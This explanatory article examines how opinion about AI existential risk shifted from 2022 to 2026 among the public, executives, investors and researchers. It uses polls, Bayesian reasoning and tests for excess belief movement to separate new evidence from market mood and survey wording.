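# Shifts in opinion about AI risk and how to tell new evidence from market mood

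## Whose opinion about AI risk shifts, and which risk it concerns

The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of politics and business news in the years after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The gravest danger in dispute is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics call people who take this risk seriously "doomers", a label many of them would not choose for themselves. Doom-skeptical sentiment, or publicly expressed doubt that AI will cause catastrophe, has risen several times since ChatGPT's launch, most visibly among people who run AI companies, fund them or make policy for them. Such a rise may follow new evidence about the risk, but it may also follow the stock market, a company's commercial plans or an unannounced switch to discussing a different risk.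 The first step in telling these apart is to identify whose opinion changed and which risk it concerns.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted in full. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do about any intellectual task a person can) "effectively proven wrong". Nine months later, a similar retreat concerned jobs. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, had spent a year warning that AI would eliminate much of white-collar employment, and Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are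 both walking back their AI jobs* that both were backing away from those warnings.

The American public did not follow them. The polling company YouGov has asked people several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in June 2025, shortly before GPT-5 (YouGov, 2025), and 45% the following spring (YouGov, 2026). On a broader measure, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, and 52% in June 2026. Differences of two points are too small to count as a rise, but neither series appears to show concern easing. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks blamed the public's distrust on a billion-dollar "Doomer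 Industrial Complex".

A less exotic explanation is that officials, executives and survey respondents were often talking about different things.

### The groups and where their opinion shows

Polls are the main source of evidence on the general public's opinion. Pollsters can ask new samples the same question every few months, so the public is the easiest group to follow over time. But the answers give little detail, since someone who ticks "somewhat concerned" gives no reasons and no probability. Sample sizes also vary widely. YouGov's April 2023 figure is based on 20,810 adults, its spring 2026 figure on 1,099 adult citizens, and Pew's June 2026 figure on 3,488 adults.

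Company leaders explain their reasons at length in public, and they have a great deal of money at stake in how the public responds. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) noted that the softer talk about jobs came amid rumors that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon go public and a surge of consumer hostility to AI. Leaders also disagree with one another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that in the same week that Altman said he had been wrong about jobs, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labor on a very large scale. The day before, Rogelberg had counted Anthropic's own chief executive among those backing down. It is therefore misleading to attribute an opinion to "the industry," even when the term refers to a single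 company.

Investors rarely publish a view on extinction, and their opinion shows mostly in prices. Market mood, meaning optimism or pessimism about AI as an investment, was very low in November 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that shares in Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the Nasdaq index fell 17.9%. *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, jumped by as much as 25% on 16 November, and quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist on "a lot of technology doubts".

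Such doubts are mainly about whether spending on AI will pay off, and the Nvidia figure is an unclear measure even of that. The shares fell despite strong earnings, and Bomey lists tightening credit, a scandal around the company's departing chief executive, a reported accounting investigation and votes against data centers alongside the fear that AI spending cannot last. A share price also doesn't show whether an investor thinks AI is harmless or thinks it is dangerous and unprofitable.

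The best sources on AI researchers' opinions are expert surveys, which collect numerical estimates, followed by interviews and public statements. Researchers have been split for years. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, were warning of disaster, while LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability". Obsolete reports that 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, interviewed after GPT-5, were still convinced that AGI would be extremely dangerous. That is weak evidence about researchers at large, because the interviewers had picked people already committed to the cause. The interviews are more useful for showing which opinions changed. Most interviewees said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later, but their views on the danger itself had hardly changed, a difference that headlines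 about doomers being right or wrong leave out.

Most people learn what other groups think about AI risk from commentators' columns, newsletters and blogs. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post, adding that he was pleased with GPT-5 and that it did not support the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian. Commentators are quick to announce that opinion has changed and can do so on little evidence. One newsletter's announcement in May 2026 was based, by its own account, on one essay and a few market signals.

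Some people belong to several groups. Sacks was both an investor and a government official, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, noted that Sacks's firm had moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he took up the White House role. His post is best read as commentary, because it is a published argument, not a trade or a survey response. It is more important not to count him twice, once under "investors" and again under "the industry".

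### What "doom" refers to

At least five kinds of harm travel under the same vocabulary. The table sets each beside the nearest item in YouGov's spring 2026 survey.

| Risk | What would happen | Nearest item in the survey | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI causes the death of all humans | The end of the human race on Earth | 18% |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or shut down AI systems | A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% |
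| Mass job loss | AI takes over so much work that large numbers of people lose their employment | The replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Misuse | People use AI to harm other people | The creation of harmful weapons | 44% |
| Everyday harms | AI damages ordinary life, for instance through fakes or lost privacy | The spread of misleading deepfakes | 63% |

YouGov asked about extinction in a separate question and had each respondent rate ten other harms, chosen at random from a list of fifteen. Some of these harms match the categories of risk only loosely. A "decline of human oversight" could mean a bank that lets software refuse loans, which is very different from machines that nobody can switch off. Loss of control also overlaps with extinction but is not the same, because humanity could lose its say over its own future and survive. The definition of existential risk covers that case too.

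Opinions about these harms do not always move together. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. In the same June survey, 31% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. That survey could be cited as evidence that fear of AI was growing or that it was fading. Answers about job loss also depend on whose jobs the question covers. In spring 2026, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI.

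Surveys that mention survival also blur the distinction between misuse and loss of control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may have been thinking of people misusing AI as much as of AI acting on its own.

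*Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?* (2026), a newsletter from The AI Daily Brief, shows how the word "doom" can shift in meaning from one harm to another. It opens with how the culture talks about "AI and jobs", and the evidence that follows concerns work and revenue: an unemployment rate of 4.3%, software-engineering job postings up 18% from a turning point the previous May, a column by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* on why the job apocalypse probably won't happen, and sales at Anthropic that had more than quadrupled since January. Extinction does not come up, yet by the end the newsletter welcomes a pause in "AI doomerism", and a reader who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that people had stopped fearing extinction. An unemployment rate of 4.3% is some evidence about mass job loss in the near term and almost none about extinction, and the sales growth would be unlikely to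 reassure someone who feared powerful AI.

Press definitions of "doomer" can be wider still. In a January article about Sacks, Fortune (2026) described the doomer mindset as the view that "unconstrained AI will eventually amount to a net negative for humanity". Two months later, 46% of Americans told YouGov they expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Under that definition, a large part of the country may be doomers, and a claim that doomers were wrong about the speed of progress towards AGI has no bearing on what most of them believe.

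### Risk assessment, worry and salience

A person's risk assessment is their estimate of how likely a stated harm is. Worry is how they feel about it. Salience is how much the issue is on their mind, or where it ranks among their priorities. Each can change without the others, although people treat the three as one quantity in everyday speech.

Hinton is the clearest case of someone whose feelings about AI risk lagged far behind his high estimate of it. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lambert, who visited him that spring for *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (2023), found him lively, relaxed and amused. "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," Hinton told him. He believed it only intellectually, because the prospect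 was "too awful". He nevertheless acted on his estimate when he resigned.

Lambert's interview also shows that Hinton's argument for danger had stayed about the same while his timeline changed. As early as 2015 he had remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time he expected AI to take until at least 2070 to match the brain, and he felt no great urgency because he cares more about things that happen in his children's lifetime. By 2023 he thought the date was much closer, which made the argument pressing.

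Far more voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction than rank it among their top issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI. Roughly 4% named AI without thinking extinction likely. Their reasons are not clear from the poll results, though jobs would be an obvious guess. The title's "don't care" overstates the findings, because a voter may care a good deal about extinction and still name the cost of living and health care when limited to two answers.

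When Altman said he had been wrong about jobs, he was revising a forecast. Pew's question about concern and excitement measures how people feel about AI in daily life, so the two could move in opposite directions without anyone disagreeing. Altman's revision is better compared with the public's own forecast. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, a month after Altman's remark. On jobs, then, the public and the most prominent executives did move in opposite directions. The evidence for such a split in August 2025 is weaker, because Sacks was disputing a forecast about how fast AI would improve itself, while YouGov's series on extinction mostly tracks concern.

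### Chronology, November 2022 to November 2026

Linking a shift in opinion to a cause requires dates. Most of the dates for resignations and open letters come from Lichtenberg, and the earliest from Lambert.

- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which gains 100 million users within two months.
- March 2023: Bengio, Elon Musk and thousands of others sign a letter calling for a six-month halt to work on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
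- Spring 2023: Hinton leaves Google; Lambert dates the resignation to 31 March, Lichtenberg to May.
- November 2023: Altman loses his post as head of OpenAI and soon regains it.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike resign amid disputes over safety.
- Early 2025: Amodei predicts that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Fortune (2026) later recalled.
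- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5; Sacks publishes his post on Saturday 9 August, going by Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).
- November 2025: Sacks blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI.
- January 2026: Sacks warns that pessimism could cost the United States the AI race.
- February 2026: Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, gives white-collar work 12 to 18 months until full automation; Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".
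- May 2026: Altman calls "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term on 1 May, and on 26 May says that he misjudged AI's effect on jobs.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his warning draws more than 100 million views within days.
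- 6 October 2026: Nvidia's share price reaches its all-time high.
- Early November 2026: AI shares sell off after midterm voters back limits on data centers, and the Nasdaq enters a correction (a fall of more than 10% from a recent high), as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after the largest initial public offering ever.
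- 20 November 2026: Anthropic's shares fall 8.5% and Nvidia's 14%.

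## What new evidence and market mood each predict

An observation counts as new evidence about AI risk if it is more probable when the risk is high than when it is low, or the reverse. Even a dull product launch or a resignation letter may qualify. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, uses one multiplication to calculate how far each should move someone's estimate.

### How far a weak release should lower an estimate

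The rule is simplest in odds. A 10% risk of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that the catastrophe happens for every nine that it doesn't. To take account of an observation, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the catastrophe is coming ÷ its probability if it is not)

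Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then a company releases a disappointing model. If such a release is twice as likely in a low-risk world (one where no catastrophe is coming) as in a high-risk world, the odds halve to 1 to 18 and the risk falls to about 5.3%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1 to 10.8 and the risk falls to about 8.5%.

| Starting estimate | After a ratio of 1.2 against | After a ratio of 2 against | Ratio needed to reach 1% |
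|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 99 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 11.1% | about 25 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 11 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.6% | about 5 |

"The doomers were wrong" is a much stronger claim than "the doomers should be a little less worried". If it means that a reasonable person should lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%, a disappointing release must be 11 times as likely in a low-risk world as in a high-risk one. Its probability in a high-risk world could then be at most about 9%, so people who feared catastrophe would need to have nearly ruled out a letdown like GPT-5. Those who expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within a year or so perhaps had, and the release could be strong evidence against that forecast. Someone who feared AGI in the 2030s had little reason to expect anything special in August 2025.

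Small pieces of evidence can add up, but slowly. It takes 14 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, for the combined ratio to pass 11. A weak release, a hundred columns about it and the fall in share prices the next morning are not independent, so together they count as little more than one observation.

One researcher's published revision gives a sense of realistic ratios. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates when AI will be able to automate all AI research and development. The author's probability that this will happen by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15% over the year, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The odds therefore fell by ratios of about 1.9 and 1.2. The author had thought it plausible that AI progress in 2025 would be very fast, with models perhaps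 managing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, the length of task that models could manage doubled about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without any very large jump.

Even these ratios are too high for GPT-5 alone. The author later told a reader that the release was mostly an occasion to write up the year, and that the revision "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The same reader had suggested that OpenAI might have kept the release modest to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, put price pressure on Anthropic or avoid alarming the public. Each of these motives could as easily produce a disappointing model in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one, which pushes the ratio toward 1.

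Redwood Research's figures also concern when powerful AI arrives, not whether it causes a catastrophe. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe if full automation comes by 2033 and, for simplicity, ignores later danger. Cutting the chance of automation by then from 50% to 45% lowers that person's estimate of the overall risk from 10% to 9%. Someone who expects automation later rather than never should revise by less, as most of the safety researchers interviewed after GPT-5 did.

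The news that people follow most closely may also be a poor guide to extinction risk. In a study with eight superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), the Forecasting Research Institute compared popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms with questions drawn from structured interviews with experts. The interview-based questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times more informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, though this figure is rough because the sample was so small. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. One of the strongest cruxes due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities. Customers' reactions to a chatbot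 are much weaker evidence about the risk than such a finding would be.

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. Participants treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at signals that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People therefore tend to overreact to a release with a ratio of 1.2, while one with a ratio of 2 is just strong enough for them to underreact.

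Augenblick and colleagues found the same bias where real money was at stake, in sports betting and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, but in the final two weeks they moved by the right amount or too little. An AI catastrophe, if it comes, may be decades away. If the pattern carries over, most reactions to AI news will be too large, whether the news is reassuring or alarming.

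### Predictable updating

Anyone who would become less worried after a disappointing release has to become more worried after an impressive one. Suppose again that someone puts the risk at 10%, and that the chance of a disappointing release is 60% in a low-risk world and 30% in a high-risk world. The overall chance of a disappointing release is then 57%, and it would lower the estimate to 5.3%. The chance of an impressive release is 43%, and it would raise the estimate to 16.3%. Weighted by those chances, the two new estimates average 10%, which is where the person started. Someone who expects their estimate to average 8% after the release should already have lowered it to 8%.

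*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, says that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. By this principle, a commentator who took GPT-5 as a reason for comfort should be able to say how much more worried an impressive GPT-5 would have made them. If it would not have made them more worried, the release was not what persuaded them.

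The principle is easy to overstate, as Joe Carlsmith, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A rational person can often predict the direction in which their confidence will change, but they cannot expect a gain or loss on average. For example, a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper will almost certainly become one point more confident, but has a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident.

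In his main example, someone thinks a future model, GPT-6, has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their overall estimate is therefore 42%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith worries that people don't do this calculation with conviction. Beforehand, the same person might guess that a scary GPT-6 would mean only a 20% risk, for an overall estimate of 18%. Then the model arrives, about as capable as they had expected, and they jump to 50%. The only thing that surprised them was how it felt to use the model. He thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant advanced systems being built by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would feel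 about 92% sure that things would be fine when he saw such systems. On reflection, he did not expect to feel that sure, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The same mistake can produce relief. Someone who always expected gradual progress, and who relaxes when a gradual improvement arrives, has learned very little. Carlsmith notes that machines sometimes seem less frightening up close simply because they appear in an ordinary world, where the user "still [has] back pain". He doesn't dismiss such reactions, though, because people have more information later, and he would rather they admit a mistake than keep an old estimate just to be consistent.

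The direction of a shift in opinion therefore isn't enough to show whether the shift is rational. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to grow calmer as the years pass without one. But Carlsmith also gives a counterexample from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If the person travels a mile without seeing a "No waterfall" sign, the risk rises to 10%. The person could have predicted that rise with 80% confidence while still expecting to survive. People who think AGI is likely but probably safe are in much the same position.

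The size of changes is easier to check. A rational person should see at most a 1-in-x chance that their estimate will ever grow x-fold, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would exceed the present one. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see no more than a 50% chance of reaching 2%, and no more than a 10% chance of reaching 10%. The limit on falls is looser. A person at 10% could be up to 91% confident of someday reaching 1%, if they also saw a 9% chance of becoming certain of catastrophe instead.

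Repeated swings in an estimate are more suspicious than any single change. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational person whose estimate is 20% can expect at most a 2/3 chance of it reaching 30%, and from 30%, at most a 7/8 chance of it returning to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is less than half a percent.

### A test for beliefs that move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require listing swings in advance or judging what the news meant. Let p be a person's probability that some event will happen. Their uncertainty is p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Their movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who revises by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

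The proof is short. If p changes to q, then the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero, as does its sum over any number of steps. Intuitively, a person who keeps changing their mind should be learning something, and should on average end up more certain.

A person who starts at 10% has an expected lifetime movement of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if they eventually learn the answer. A ten-point change adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the expected total equals nine such changes. The final change, when the person learns the answer, also counts toward the total. If they stay at 10% until then, that change has a 90% chance of adding 0.01 and a 10% chance of adding 0.81, which already averages 0.09. Moving from 10% to 20% and back adds 0.02 and leaves the person exactly as uncertain as before.

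The budget is an average, and people can exceed it while updating rationally. Someone whose estimate rises to 20% for good reason still has an expected 0.16 of movement to come. This makes it hard to show that any one person is updating irrationally. With a starting estimate of 10%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating at the usual 5% level only if total movement exceeds 1.64. A person who changed their estimate by ten points every month would take more than 13 years to reach that total. The ten round trips between 20% and 30% add up to only 0.2, although a rational person would very rarely make them. The cutoff is conservative because it has to allow for every possible pattern of news.

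The test works better on many people's forecasts together, and even then Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across the data is at least 3. They applied it to 3,408 volunteer forecasters who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those whose beliefs moved too much early in the year tended to repeat this later. Some excess movement is therefore normal even among regular forecasters. If AI forecasters' beliefs also moved 20% too much, that alone would not be a reason to think the stock market was responsible.

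Several other limits matter for AI risk:

- The event has to stay fixed. "Extinction by 2100" qualifies, but "catastrophe within ten years" refers to a different period each time someone asks.
- Noise looks like movement. If a person's stated estimate is randomly off by about 3 points each time, every new answer adds about 0.0018. Fifty answers add 0.09, which is the entire budget for someone at 10%.
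- A single person's record can't show that they moved too little, since some rational people change their minds in tiny steps.
- Excess movement does not reveal its cause. Forgetting earlier evidence and overreacting to new evidence both produce it.

Poll results don't qualify, because the share of people who give an answer is not anyone's probability. For example, squaring the six-point rise in concern about extinction that YouGov found in spring 2025 would measure nothing. Six percent of adults might have become concerned, or many more might have changed their minds in both directions. A repeated cross-section, which asks a fresh sample the same question each time, can't distinguish these cases.

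### Rival explanations and their predictions

Market mood is only one possible reason for opinion to change more than the evidence warrants. Commercial or political interests may lead people to state views they don't hold. Attention can change which arguments come to mind. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in their heads at once, so their estimates vary with whichever part is most vivid that day. The people speaking may also change, or the measurement may be noisy. The predictions below are deductions from how each mechanism would work, not findings.

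| Explanation | Timing | Who moves | Which questions move | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | After the observation | People on both sides, including some with an interest in resisting it | Those the evidence bears on, such as AGI dates after slow progress | Until contrary evidence arrives |
| Market mood | Soon after share prices or funding turn | Investors, executives and others who watch markets | AI's commercial prospects first, its dangers later if at all | Until the market turns again |
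| Commercial or political interest | Around a share listing, a vote or a bill | People with a stake, in the direction that helps them | Whichever risk threatens the stake | As long as the stake does |
| Attention | During heavy coverage | The public and commentators | Salience and worry more than risk assessment | Weeks, unless coverage continues |
| A change in who speaks | When people join, leave or go quiet | Nobody; only the average moves | Any on which old and new speakers differ | As long as the new group keeps talking |
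| Measurement noise | No link to events | No consistent group | Unrelated questions, some up and some down | Usually gone at the next measurement |

Timing is the easiest of these to check and often the least useful. A major release brings evidence, headlines and price changes in the same week, so a shift in opinion that starts that week fits at least three rows. Timing is more useful for ruling out an explanation when the shift comes at the wrong time for it. For example, a company that softens its warnings a month before a disappointing release cannot have been responding to public evidence from that release, although its staff may have seen the model early.

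Asking people for numerical estimates of AI risk, and asking again after the headlines stop, helps separate evidence from attention. If the estimates return to their old level, attention is the better explanation, unless something has since reversed the evidence. A change in how much people worry or think about AI risk, without a change in their estimates, also suggests attention.

Self-interest is harder to rule out, because people rarely admit to it. The best clue is someone speaking against their own interest. A company about to sell shares is likely to make reassuring statements whether or not its leaders are reassured, so the likelihood ratio of such a statement is close to 1. A warning from the same company at that time is more informative, but less so than it may seem, because a firm can also benefit from describing its product as immensely powerful. Self-interest also becomes a more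 plausible explanation if executives sound calmer in public while anonymous forecasts from people with similar knowledge and no stake don't change.

Average opinion about AI risk can shift a lot because different people are speaking, even if nobody has changed their mind. If five commentators put the risk at 20% and five put it at 2%, their average is 11%. If three of the more worried commentators stop writing, the average falls to about 7%. A newspaper could then report that experts had become less worried, even though none of them had. Following the same people over time is the only sure way to catch this.

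Numerical estimates allow another check for shared evidence. If everyone agrees that an observation is twice as likely if AI does not cause a catastrophe as if it does, everyone's odds of catastrophe should halve. A person at 50% should fall to 33%, and a person at 1% should fall to 0.5%. If only people who were already skeptical lower their estimates, that suggests a cause other than shared evidence. The check is imperfect because worried and skeptical people often expect AI to develop differently, so they may reasonably disagree about how much more likely the observation is without a catastrophe.

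Both explanations can also be true at once. News that AI is progressing slowly might lower both share prices and estimates of risk. Prices and opinion would then move together even if nobody's opinion depended on the market, and a chart of the two would look the same as if market mood were the cause.

### Which way mood should push

Market mood can't predict a shift in opinion about AI risk until someone specifies which way mood pushes opinion. A falling market can increase skepticism about AI doom by making AI look like a failed product, too weak to be dangerous. A rising market can also increase it, because people who are making money may not want to hear about catastrophe. If both explanations are allowed, mood can account for a wave of skepticism whatever share prices did beforehand.

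A small calculation shows how this freedom weakens the evidence. Suppose that skepticism rises in half of all months if mood has no effect. If falling prices encourage skepticism, suppose it rises in 70% of months when prices fall and 30% of months when they rise. A rise in skepticism while prices fall then favors this version of the mood theory over no effect by 1.4 to 1, and a rise in skepticism while prices rise counts against it. Now suppose someone thinks the opposite version, with the percentages swapped, is equally likely. Their combined theory predicts that skepticism rises in half of months whether prices rise or fall, exactly as if mood had no effect, so one episode provides no evidence about whether mood matters. A second episode with the same pattern would favor the combined theory by only 1.16 to 1.

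The idea that weak markets lead to doubt has some basis in how people argue. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among its reasons that stock prices do not reflect an expectation of AGI within five years. That argument uses prices as evidence, which is different from being in a gloomy mood. If traders know something about AI progress, a fall in prices could reasonably lower someone's estimate of AI's dangers a little. But if the fall came from higher interest rates or an accounting scandal, it should hardly affect that estimate.

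The expected direction of a shift in opinion also depends on which AI risk people have in mind. Investors may bid up AI shares because they expect companies to replace workers with software. Rising prices would then give office workers more reason to fear for their jobs, while making investors less willing to hear about extinction.

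## Choosing a survey measure and checking that a change is real

Between October 2025 and September 2026, four US polls put the share of Americans who take AI's threat to humanity seriously at 27%, 53%, 63% and 73%. Most of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked, so a writer who compared two of these figures could mistakenly report a collapse or a surge in fear. A shift in public opinion needs explaining only if results on the same measure have changed by more than chance would produce.

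### What each type of question measures

Many pollsters ask about concern. YouGov, for example, asks people how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". People can take this to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may tick "very concerned" because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 30% may tick "not very" out of resignation. Others may tick "very concerned" because they want the government to act. The ambiguity probably inflates the level of concern more than it distorts the trend. If YouGov keeps the wording and people misread it at a constant rate, a rise still indicates some change in opinion, though people may dread extinction more without thinking it more likely.

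Some of this concern may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, close to the 43% to 45% in its recent surveys that named AI. Perhaps most people already think of AI when they hear the general question, or many would express concern about almost anything a pollster linked to the end of humanity.

Questions about likelihood come closer to risk assessment, but the answers depend heavily on the format. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked people how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future", with no "not sure" option. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely. Each of the other four predictions was rated likely by 60% to 64%, even though some are hard to reconcile. 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence,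 and 63% that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. Many people without a settled view seem to have leaned towards "somewhat likely" whatever the prediction was. The lack of a deadline also makes it easier to agree, since the prediction could come true even centuries from now.

A condition in the question can also change its meaning. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that half of Americans thought significant harm to humanity very likely if advanced AI is developed "without proper safeguards". Someone can agree and still expect the safeguards to be in place, and "significant harm" could fall far short of extinction.

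Pollsters can also ask how risky AI is, but the answers mix probability with severity and depend on who bears the risk. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% said the same for the average American. Neither figure shows which harms people had in mind.

Rankings of top issues measure salience. For example, the 6% for AI in the poll Jain reported for the magazine The Argument depends on every other issue in the ranking. A jump in gasoline prices could push AI out of many voters' top two without changing anyone's view of AI.

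The strictest test of salience is an open-ended question, in which people name threats without seeing a list. Nobody has reminded them of AI, so those who mention it were probably already thinking about it. But someone must then sort the answers and decide, for instance, whether "computers" counts as AI. A list makes the answers easy to sort but reminds people of AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of 1,128 adult citizens surveyed in August 2025 chose robots or AI when invited to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and a meteor or asteroid 22%. Without the list, AI's share would probably have been lower.

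The 16% does not measure how many people think AI might cause extinction, though it is easy to misread that way. Someone who sees a 10% chance of that could still leave AI out because they think three other causes are likelier. People who think extinction is almost impossible could also pick AI as the least implausible cause. A further 3% chose a zombie apocalypse, so a few percent of the answers in any similar result may be jokes or careless clicks.

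### Four polls compared

The most alarming of the four results comes from the question that is easiest to agree with. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the question from the September Quinnipiac University Poll: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Both "could" and "potentially" soften the claim, and a threat to survival may not end in extinction, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can easily answer "somewhat concerned". A poll for the news outlet Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), offered different degrees of risk as answers. In the table, quotation marks show pollsters' own words, and the other wordings are paraphrases from published accounts.

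| Poll | Question | Sample and dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 1,770 adults, 23–27 October 2025 | 53% likely (20% very, 34% somewhat, before rounding) |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
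| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Adults nationwide, published 30 September 2026 | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

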